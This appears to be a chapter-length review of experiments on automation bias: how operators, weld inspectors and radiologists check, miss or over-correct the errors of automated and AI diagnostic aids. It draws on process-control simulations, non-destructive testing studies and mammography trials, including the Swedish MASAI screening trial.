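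The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row. Over those faults, students with the aid ordered the right repair almost every time, while students without it did so 91% of the time. Those with the aid also opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, so they were still checking. When the aid then gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students with the aid followed that diagnosis. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

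The share of participants who followed the wrong diagnosis was 43% with the diagnosis alone, 50% with the list of actions and 36% with the fully automatic repair. These differences were not statistically significant, but groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference.

For the students, the report's two probabilities were *h* = 24/42, or 0.57, and *f* close to zero. They checked the aid better than most of the baggage screeners checked theirs, and they still did better with it than without it. If these rates stayed the same, an aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before the students did better without it. An error rate below that could still be too high in a plant where one wrong repair can cause an explosion.

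Students who used the most automated aid were also more likely to skip the control actions needed to verify a complex diagnosis. When they had to work without the aid again, they controlled the oxygen level slightly worse than at the start, while students who had used the other aids had improved. Their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer. The decline in control fits Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they no longer use, although it was small after only two hours with the aid.

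### People who looked but did not see

Of the 18 students who made errors, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check the aid, and those readings plainly contradicted it. The other seven had left out at least one necessary reading.

The students who followed the wrong diagnosis may have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, or they may not have taken in what they saw. The time they spent on each reading suggests the second explanation. They kept to their usual pace, while students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

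In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's final, wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was actually much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but accepted the diagnosis anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

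Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look directly at something and fail to notice it. They consider it unlikely that the students misunderstood the readings or reinterpreted them to fit the diagnosis, because the students were well trained and the contradiction was clear. The three reports of a normal nitrogen flow leave some doubt about this. A student who expected a normal value might have misread the display, or paid it no attention and given the expected value when asked. Four people are too few to show which happened. Either way, looking at the evidence did not help the student.

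Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review earlier research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explain both complacency and most automation bias by where people direct their attention. Complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A person may then skip readings, or open them out of habit while thinking about something else. According to Manzey and colleagues, such a habit can grow because each correct diagnosis increases trust and the person puts less effort into checking. When nothing bad happens as a result, the lower effort seems justified.

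This account helps to explain why warnings have so little effect. The students had followed the instruction to check, opening nearly all the right readings, but an instruction can't keep people attentive once they have repeated the same steps many times and never found anything.

A plant can't rely on a log of opened screens to show that its operators check the aid. In the first experiment, such a log would have shown a complete check for 11 of the 18 students who made the error. Requiring operators to open the raw signal before they accept a diagnosis would not have stopped those 11. Requiring them to type in the value might not help much either, given Bainbridge's doubts about having operators keep a log. Asking operators for their own diagnosis before they see the aid's, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for AI agents, might be a better test of attention, but the Berlin experiments did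 not try this.

### Training with wrong diagnoses

Seeing the aid fail leads people to check it more thoroughly than being told that it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this by having the aid give some participants wrong diagnoses during their AutoCAMS training. According to a later summary by Manzey and colleagues, these participants checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. Across all groups, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the final test, and most of them had not verified it properly.

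The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues examined the effect of a single failure more closely. The 88 students, in four groups of 22, all used the most automated aid. For two groups, its very first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. The table gives the number of students who followed that last diagnosis:

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Aid had not failed before | Aid had failed at the start |
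|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing the aid fail once early on cut the errors by about three quarters. In the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not, and did not take significantly longer to decide.

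In the second experiment, the error rate among students who had not seen a failure was about half that of the first experiment. Students in that second experiment had an extra practice session, which may explain some of the difference, but the samples are also small enough for chance to matter.

Parasuraman and Manzey state in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The later result does not really contradict this, because two students still made the error after seeing the aid fail. But a fall from 20% to 5% is still well worth having for a plant manager.

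How long the benefit lasts is much less certain. The longest interval between the two failures was about two hours of work. Over that time, the students' trust in the aid slowly recovered while their checking stayed nearly complete, which suggests that people can come to trust an aid again without becoming careless. But both students who made the error after an early failure were in the group with the longer interval. Two people are too few to show that the effect was fading, and the experiment did not retest students after weeks or months, whereas an aid in a control room might go a year without a serious error.

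The simulation also made the aid's mistakes easy to learn from. If a student ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red afterward. At Texas City, by contrast, operators had repeatedly filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range without any visible harm, so they came to believe from experience that it was safe.

Training may not carry over to failures that people haven't practised. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants operate a similar simulation. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while the others only heard that the aid might fail. Those who had experienced missed alarms watched the plant more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and were just as likely to follow a wrong one, as 75% of all participants did.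 Experiencing missed alarms seems to have taught participants that the aid could miss a fault, but not that it could also misdiagnose one.

A trainer would therefore have to include every important kind of failure, which is possible only if someone can list them in advance. Listing them is fairly easy for a simple alarm, which can miss a fault or report one that isn't there. It is harder for an AI system trained on examples, because engineers may not know which unfamiliar conditions will make it fail. Varied failures might teach people a more general caution, but the failures in these experiments varied too little to test this.

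The tests also covered only part of the problem operators face. In AutoCAMS, a student who read the right values carefully could always find the truth, whereas the day operator at Texas City could have read his level display just as carefully and still been wrong. Operators also need practice with false readings, including in finding a second source such as the flow meters. BP had no simulator on which its operators could rehearse a startup or other abnormal conditions, and had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight.

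### Counting the operator as a safety barrier

Engineers use the term "barrier" for a safeguard they rely on to stop an accident, such as a relief valve or an alarm. Many companies also treat the operator's monitoring as a barrier. *Transitioning to Autonomy* (McLeod, 2026) devotes a chapter to this use of monitoring and presents a tool for assessing it. McLeod has worked on human factors in hazardous industries for more than 40 years. His book focuses on the period after a company introduces automation, when the people who used to control a process have to learn to supervise it.

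Treating monitoring as a barrier is useful if the company tests it as it would test a valve. BP did not do this even for its instruments. A safety review had concluded that nobody needed to plan for an overfilled tower because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. Yet BP never put either on its list of critical instruments, and the CSB found no record of work on the transmitter in the previous five years. In 2004, the refinery's managers also decided to rely more on people and procedures and less on new equipment, although the company had been cutting the number of operators for years.

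The Berlin results suggest that a company could make a further error in its risk calculations by treating the aid and the operator as independent barriers. Suppose that an aid gives a wrong diagnosis once in 1,000 faults. In the first experiment, one student in 14 (about 7%) misdiagnosed the critical fault without an aid. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate that the aid and the operator are both wrong about once in 14,000 faults. But 43% of the students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. At that rate, the operator would follow a wrong diagnosis about once in 2,300 faults, six times as often as the engineer calculated.

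The exact factor is unreliable, since it rests on a single error in a group of 14 students. But the mistake in the calculation is a general one, because the aid changes how operators look at the readings, so their record from before it arrived is a poor guide to how well they will catch its errors. To estimate that, a company would have to give its own operators wrong diagnoses on a simulator, during an otherwise busy shift, and repeat the test some months later with a kind of failure they had not practised.

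## Eddy-current inspection: checking an automated list of defects

An inspector looking for cracks in a weld may get a list of defects from software. The list can leave out a real defect, include a false one or give a wrong size. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, planted all three kinds of error in such a list and gave it to trainee inspectors. They corrected some of the errors but added more of their own.

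### From a coil to a list

Eddy-current testing finds flaws at or near the surface of a metal part without damaging it. An alternating current in a coil produces a changing magnetic field, which induces circular currents, called eddy currents, in the metal below. A crack diverts these currents, which changes the coil's electrical behaviour. A machine moves the coil over the part, and software turns the signal at each point into a coloured pixel.

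A crack then appears as a patch that stands out from the background. Inspectors call this patch an indication. Harmless features, such as the screws used to lift a lid, also produce indications. If the strongest pixel in a patch reaches a set threshold, the inspector has to report the patch and measure its size. Size matters because nuclear plants and airlines may keep using a part with a small defect, as long as inspectors regularly check how much it has grown.

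Software can find and measure defects, leaving the inspector to check its list and sign the report. Bertović, a psychologist at Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing (BAM), became interested in this arrangement while studying inspection methods for canisters that will hold buried nuclear waste. Experts rated eddy-current testing as less prone to human failure than other methods, partly because software helped find defects. She wanted to know what happens when inspectors trust such software and it fails.

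### Seven errors in one list

Seventy trainees took part, and Bertović analysed the results of 68. They knew the basics of materials testing but had never evaluated this kind of data, so they first had half an hour of training. Each trainee then received seven images of canister welds with 36 real defects, along with reports that supposedly came from an automated aid. Bertović had prepared the reports herself, and they omitted three defects, gave wrong sizes for two and listed two that did not exist.

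Half of the trainees were told in their instructions that the aid's results were "almost always correct", and the other half that they were "not always correct". Both groups had to check that the list was complete and the sizes were accurate. To do this properly, they had to zoom in on each indication and measure it.

Screen recordings of 44 trainees show that all of them opened every image, but only 57% zoomed in on all 36 defects and only 39% measured them all. All 68 trainees accepted at least one of the planted errors.

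The table gives averages per trainee. The third column follows by subtraction from the two beside it.

| Type of error | In the aid's list | Accepted by the trainee | Added by the trainee | In the final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing defect | 3 | 1.75 | 0.31 | 2.06 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 | 3.85 | 4.82 |
| False defect | 2 | 1.07 | 0.40 | 1.47 |
| All | 7 | 3.79 | 4.56 | 8.35 |

The trainees accepted a little over half of the planted errors, and their final reports contained more errors than the list they started with. The check raised the share of defects detected from 91% to 94%, but the share of detected defects with a correct size fell from 94% to 86%. Both changes were statistically significant.

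Omitting a defect from the list is usually worse than listing it at the wrong size, because nobody will monitor an unlisted defect. But underestimating a crack's size can also leave a dangerously cracked part in service.

For sizes alone, the check did more harm than good because the aid was seldom wrong. The trainees changed about half of the wrong sizes, but some of the new sizes may have been wrong, so *h* was at most 0.52. They changed about 11% of the correct sizes to wrong ones, so *f* was 0.11. At these rates, checking the sizes would help only if the aid got more than about one in six wrong, and it got two of 33 wrong.

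### Why they accepted errors

Trainees who accepted two or three of the aid's three omissions had zoomed in and measured less often than the others. Bertović takes this as a sign of complacency, but the link comes partly from how she counted. Her count of zoomed-in defects included the three omitted ones, and a trainee would normally zoom in on one of those only after noticing it.

Her results for errors on the list avoid this problem. Trainees who accepted more of the false defects and wrong sizes zoomed in less often but did not measure significantly less often. Some may have measured a defect and still not noticed that the aid had given the wrong size, much like the Berlin students who opened the right readings but missed the contradiction.

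The experiment had no group working without the aid, so it can't show how many of the missing defects the trainees would have found on their own. This makes it weaker evidence of automation bias than Skitka's comparison of students with and without an aid.

Willingness to take risks may also have affected what trainees accepted. Those who scored low on a risk-taking questionnaire accepted on average 2.41 of the four false defects and wrong sizes, compared with 1.66 for those who scored high. Both groups accepted about the same number of missing defects. The questionnaire was not very consistent, and Bertović had to drop some of its questions before using it. She recommends that inspectors feel free to speak up when a result looks wrong, but she does not recommend recklessness.

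### Why they spoiled correct sizes

About 71% of the trainees changed at least one correct size. This looks like disuse, but distrust does not seem to be the reason, because trainees who rated their own performance above the aid's did not change more correct results than the others.

Bertović thinks it more likely that many trainees misunderstood the task or made mistakes with the spreadsheet. They had to outline every pixel above a certain strength that touched the rest of the patch along a side, not just at a corner. The spreadsheet calculated the required strength for each defect from its strongest pixel, which the trainee had to type in. A trainee who forgot this step or used the wrong sheet would get the wrong size even after measuring carefully.

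Two other findings support her explanation. She had excluded two trainees because they changed nearly every size, apparently without understanding the rule, and others may have understood only part of it. In a separate experiment with ultrasonic images and no aid, participants measured five or six of 34 defects incorrectly. The images and thresholds were different, but the similar number of errors suggests that the trainees were not very good at measuring.

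Misuse and disuse therefore poorly describe how the trainees handled the sizes. They had the same image as the aid and repeated its calculation by hand, less accurately. Bainbridge warned against this kind of check. A company could check the sizes better by running the software on sample welds with defects of known size. It could also tell inspectors to overrule a size only when their own measurement differs from it by more than their usual measuring error.

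The experiment counted each size as either right or wrong, so it does not show how large the errors were. An outline one pixel too wide might not affect whether a part stays in service. A size counted as right if it followed the rule for reading the image, but finding a defect's true size would require cutting the metal open.

Eleven trainees accepted only one planted error and 16 left all the correct results alone, but no trainee did both. With groups this small, that could easily be due to chance. Across all the trainees, accepting planted errors and spoiling correct results were almost unrelated, so training that reduces one kind of mistake might not reduce the other.

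### "Almost always correct"

Bertović had expected trainees to check less if the instructions described the aid as highly reliable. But both groups rated the aid's performance about equally after the task. She took this to mean that the description had not changed their opinion of the aid, and did not examine its effect on their errors further.

The result is weak evidence that a supplier's claims have no influence. "Almost always correct" and "not always correct" can describe the same aid. She had avoided "always correct" because she had heard that technicians would not believe it. The training also taught everyone what to do if the aid made a mistake.

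The trainees could also discover errors early themselves, because the first planted error was always among the first ten defects. Almost 80% caught at least one error in the first third of the task. Those who caught one among the first seven defects accepted an average of 2.86 of the seven errors, compared with 4.12 for those who caught their first one later. Seeing an error may have made them more careful, as it did in the Berlin experiments, but careful people also tend to notice errors sooner.

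Real software would probably make fewer errors. Bertović suggests that later experiments use a single error that comes late in the task. She also recommends training that lets inspectors experience the aid's failures and explains why they happen.

### Adding a second inspector

Companies also have a second person repeat or check the inspection to catch errors, a practice inspectors call the four-eyes principle. Psychologists have often found that people put in less effort when they share a task, an effect called social loafing. Bertović tested for this in two experiments with ultrasonic images, and neither gave the result she expected.

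In the first, 29 people, mostly trainees, searched 20 images with 37 indications to report. Each did the task twice, once after reading that they were working alone and once after reading that a partner would repeat the task. They did equally well both times, missing about one indication and reporting no false ones. But the task was short, and people may have kept the same approach the second time regardless of the instructions.

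In the second, 55 people checked a list, supposedly from another inspector, that contained 13 errors. Some of them read that this inspector had years of experience, which should have made them check less carefully but made no difference. Only five people rated the supposed inspector's work above their own.

Bertović had meant to plant only nine errors. The company that supplied the images also supplied the answer key, but when she later checked it with an algorithm, she found that some of the sizes did not follow the rule used in the experiment. Anyone who tests inspectors with planted errors also needs to check the answer key carefully.

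The people checking the list produced reports with fewer missing and false defects than the list, but just as many wrong sizes. She suggests that they worked harder to make up for a poor partner, an effect known as social compensation. But the comparison shows only that their reports were better than a deliberately faulty list. To show extra effort, she would have needed a group that checked a better list or worked without one.

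### Keeping the second reading blind

Despite these results, Bertović argues that the second inspector should not see the first one's findings or know what decisions followed. An inspector called in after a colleague has found a serious defect should not know about it either, because this would change what they expect to see. She also recommends re-inspecting larger areas, not just the places with suspected defects.

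Her argument rests mainly on earlier research into shared work, since her own experiments did not compare blind with informed readings. It is still persuasive, because an inspector who starts from a finished list can check each entry, but nothing on the list draws attention to a defect that was left out.

A German nuclear safety standard requires the plant owner and an authorised inspector to carry out certain manual ultrasonic tests independently. But practitioners told Bertović that in other industries the second person is often a supervisor who looks only at the report sheet. She thinks it is wrong to call this the four-eyes principle.

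A blind reading also gives a company a way to estimate how many defects both inspectors missed. Suppose the first finds 30 defects, the second finds 24, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 34. The second inspector found 20 of the first one's 30 defects, or two thirds. If that inspector finds two thirds of all defects, the total is

30 × 24 / 20 = 36

so about two are still undetected. The estimate assumes that the two inspectors miss defects independently. If both tend to miss the faint ones, the true number is higher. Two readings of the same image also share any fault in the scan.

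Reading everything twice doubles the work. Bertović suggests second readings at irregular intervals, and how often they happen would depend on how many errors they catch. An inspector could check software in the same way by reading some of the images before seeing its list of defects.

### When two AI models disagree

Newer systems can apply a second reading to the AI itself. *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this at the University of Strathclyde on carbon-fibre parts like those used in aircraft. A robot arm rolled an ultrasonic probe over two samples containing 36 artificial defects. The probe sent sound into the material and recorded the echoes.

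Robots already do much of the scanning in the aircraft industry, but people still interpret most of the data. For the wing cover of a mid-sized airliner, this takes about 40 minutes, and an hour or more longer if there are defects. Tunukovic and colleagues describe several ways to divide this work:

| Level | What the AI does | What the inspector does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marks suspicious areas | Reviews all the data and makes every decision |
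| 2 | Two models search separately, and the system accepts what both find | Decides where the models disagree |
| 3 | A third model settles the disagreements | Supervises and can overrule the result |
| 4 | Makes all the decisions | Does not inspect the data |

The first model looked for defects in a top-down image of the part. It found all 36 and raised four false alarms. The second examined cross-sections and flagged those that differed from sound material. It missed three defects, two of them because their echoes almost merged with the echo from the back of the part. The third lay partly in a gap between two passes of the probe, so the scan recorded only part of it.

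At level 2, the two models agreed on 33 defects and left 14 areas for an inspector. Three of these were real defects and 11 were false alarms. At level 3, the third model, which analyses the full three-dimensional scan, confirmed the three real defects, and the system rejected the false alarms. The whole analysis took 94 seconds for one sample and 57 for the other.

These times are impressive, but Tunukovic and colleagues did not measure people analysing the same samples. The results also do not show how well an inspector would judge the 14 disputed areas. Even if real flaws were as easy to find as the plastic inserts used here, finding all 36 defects is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%.

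The first model found every defect by itself, so the second model's value would become clear only on parts where the first misses some. If both models miss a defect, the inspector at level 2 never sees it, just as the operator at the reject bin never sees the faulty pins that the camera passed. The models were trained on different data and use different views, which makes shared misses less likely. But both views come from the same scan, so a wider gap between two passes of the probe could cause both models to miss a defect.

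Level 1 gives the inspector a chance to find such a defect but requires reviewing everything. The inspector also sees the AI's marks, so the reading isn't blind. Tunukovic and colleagues rate the risk of failure as low at level 1, medium at level 2 and high at level 3, and warn that AI models often perform poorly on material unlike their training data. At level 3, the inspector can overrule the system but has no particular area to examine, so oversight depends heavily on whether anyone looks at the scan unprompted.

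Bertović's talk *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing* (2025) lists the division of work between people and AI among the main challenges for inspection, along with trust, responsibility and the loss of skills. In BAM's *The Role of Humans in NDT*, an interview about her research, she says that good algorithms alone do not make people use a system safely, and that designers have to consider its users from the start.

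Another BAM publication, *Human-in-the-Loop*, recommends that inspectors who work with AI learn to assess risks and reason about probabilities. At Strathclyde, about one in five disputed areas was a real defect, because the samples contained many defects. In a factory where most parts are sound, that share would be much lower, as it is for alarms at a real airport checkpoint.

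## AI readings in medicine: mammograms, heart sounds and colonoscopy

Like weld inspectors, radiologists who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) search an image for faint signs of a flaw and then grade what they find. Their grading scale, BI-RADS, runs from normal to almost certainly cancer.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what radiologists do when an aid suggests the wrong grade. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

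| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and wrongly changed about 20% of the right ones, so *h* and *f* were both about 0.2. Their check did no better than changing one suggestion in five at random. For the very experienced radiologists, *h* was 0.46 and *f* was 0.18. At those rates, the check improves the grades only if the aid is wrong more than 28% of the time, and here it was wrong 30% of the time. Neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart, so some of the wrong changes probably reflect ordinary differences of opinion.

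Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that leads to needless tests rather than a missed cancer. The 11 inexperienced radiologists had an average of five months' experience with mammograms, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

### Why the experiment gives no rate for practice

In a clinic, how often the aid causes a wrong grade depends on how often the aid is wrong and how often the radiologist fails to correct it. Dratsch and colleagues set the aid's error rate themselves, at 12 in 40. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that this is far higher than the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings in the study.

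The second number may depend on the first, because people tend to check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail. The kind of error also matters, because a real system might err on images that radiologists also find difficult, or make mistakes that any radiologist would spot. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but the rate in a clinic could be higher or lower.

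The table also compares different mammograms with each other, rather than the same mammograms with and without the aid. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* had nine readers look at 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, which is a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but experience again seems to have helped.

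People may be misled as easily by a colleague as by an AI system. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases.

In an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for such measures is mixed. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots, it had no significant effect. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those given its normal suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether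 the course helped.

### Cancers without a mark

Radiologists can also make mistakes when the aid marks nothing. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied an early system that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty British film readers used it on 60 cases, 30 of which were cancers. The researchers had chosen many cancers that the system missed. Another 19 readers then saw the same films without the aid.

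| Cancers | Number | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers recognised 33% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it.

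Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results, so they could not assign readers at random. A later study avoided this problem by testing the same people twice. According to Sánchez, ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

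The older system placed about two marks on every case, and most were false. Readers may therefore have learned more from the absence of a mark than from a mark, and Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers found an unmarked film reassuring. This was partly reasonable, because on healthy women's films without marks, readers with the aid were right 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it. Relying on unmarked films would do less harm in ordinary screening, where cancers are rare and the aid misses only some of them, than in a test set full of cancers the aid had missed.

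The researchers had told the readers to look at the films in the usual way before consulting the aid, but this did not prevent the problem. Not all the readers noticed how much worse the aid was than in an earlier trial they had taken part in. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the aid had missed the usual share of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before.

### A heart-sound aid that gets worse

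In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people notice when an AI aid gets worse. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

The instructions said that the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

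Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. They would have scored higher by copying the AI in the first block and reversing its answers in the last. With only two possible answers, participants overruled the AI every time they were right in the last block, so *h* was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it.

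The participants did have a clue in how often they disagreed with the AI. Someone who judged 80% of the recordings correctly without help, and whose errors were independent of the AI's, would disagree with it on two or three of the first ten recordings, four or five of the next ten, five of the third ten and eight of the last ten. But a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, and participants never learned the right answers during the procedure.

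Some participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. Half of the participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, and their confidence in these first answers fell over the four blocks even though their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues found that this confidence fell sooner than trust in the AI did, but they treat self-doubt as a tentative explanation.

Real failures are usually less extreme than a fall to zero, which would make them harder to notice. But a doctor with a real patient could also consider independent evidence that the participants lacked, such as symptoms, blood pressure or an ultrasound scan. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the wrong answers in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures.

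Hospitals can use a bad system for a long time without noticing its failures. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before an independent evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can hardly estimate such rates. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to find these failures by monitoring many cases.

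### Does it help to judge first?

The participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's could then change it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same practice for people who supervise AI agents. In theory, someone who has already reached a conclusion will treat the AI's answer as a second opinion rather than a starting point.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help in this experiment. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about seven percentage points, so the result is only weak evidence that judging first lowers accuracy.

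Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that such techniques, which they call cognitive forcing, can reduce overreliance on AI. Schlicker and colleagues cite that work as one reason to expect a benefit.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* reports how accuracy changed when people saw AI feedback after making their own diagnosis. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 after wrong feedback, or by 9.6 among students. At the overall rates, the AI would have to be wrong almost three times in four before its feedback lowered average accuracy. Because these figures compare people's answers before and after the feedback, they can't show whether the same people would have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer first.

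The false claim about the AI's accuracy may explain why judging first failed with the heart sounds. Take a participant who is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If they disagree, and their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right is

0.96 × 0.2 / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 0.86

A participant who believed the instructions had good reason to defer to the AI. People who judge first can notice that they disagree with it, but they don't learn from this that its stated accuracy is no longer true.

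People may also change their first answer without looking at the evidence again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that some radiologists in training changed their grade for a mammogram because an AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked. Others changed it because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, trust in the AI was the main reason.

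A hospital that records the first answers could still use them. In the heart-sound study, they were more accurate than the final answers in each of the last three blocks. If all 24 people who judged first had been right 80% of the time, they would have disagreed with the AI about 62 times in the first block and 106 times in the second. Someone who counted these disagreements would have had reason to investigate halfway through the experiment, although the participants mostly noticed nothing.

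### The Swedish screening trial

In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. European guidelines recommend two. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and first results.

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists knew the risk score from the start, but they first read the images with the marks turned off. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, their instructions were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious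 false alarm.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to normal double reading without AI. The software failed to process 342 examinations, which radiologists read in the standard way. The table combines results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The false-alarm figures were calculated by subtraction.

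| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened (confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms.

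Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers showed, as intended, that the new procedure would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The news site ecancer reported that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%, which is more than the trial established.

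Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them a round earlier may make treatment easier, but some might never have caused harm, so treating them would have been unnecessary.

The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Hernström and colleagues report 53 more invasive cancers and 23 more that had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. Within the second group, the number of lowest-grade cancers, which are the least likely to be dangerous, was no higher. But Sánchez notes that the researchers did not measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer, so the effects on both remain unknown.

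### Why dividing the work differently can succeed

Under the Swedish procedure, a radiologist still read the mammogram when the AI gave a cancer a low score, so patients were not relying on a radiologist to notice each of the AI's mistakes. The faulty pins, by contrast, went straight from the camera to packing.

The AI also directed second readings to the examinations where they were most useful. In earlier studies with the same version of the software, 87–90% of screen-detected cancers were in the highest-scoring tenth of examinations. If that share was 87% in the trial, the radiologists found cancer in about one in 18 women with a score of 10, compared with about one in 1,100 of the others. Radiologists reading the high-risk list would see cancers much more often than usual, which should make them less likely to miss a cancer because they rarely see one.

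Dropping the second reading for women with scores of 1 to 9 probably missed few cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If 13% of those extra cancers were in women with scores of 1 to 9, giving these women only one reading would have missed about three cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group. The true number may be higher, because the cancers that only a second reader finds are likely to be hard for the AI to detect too.

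A marked area is also easier to check than a suggested grade. Sánchez proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps more when a clinician can verify its output with little effort. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot, but checking a BI-RADS grade means grading the image again, which is the kind of check Bainbridge objected to. If the radiologists recall a woman, she has further tests, which can include a biopsy and provide evidence beyond the original mammogram.

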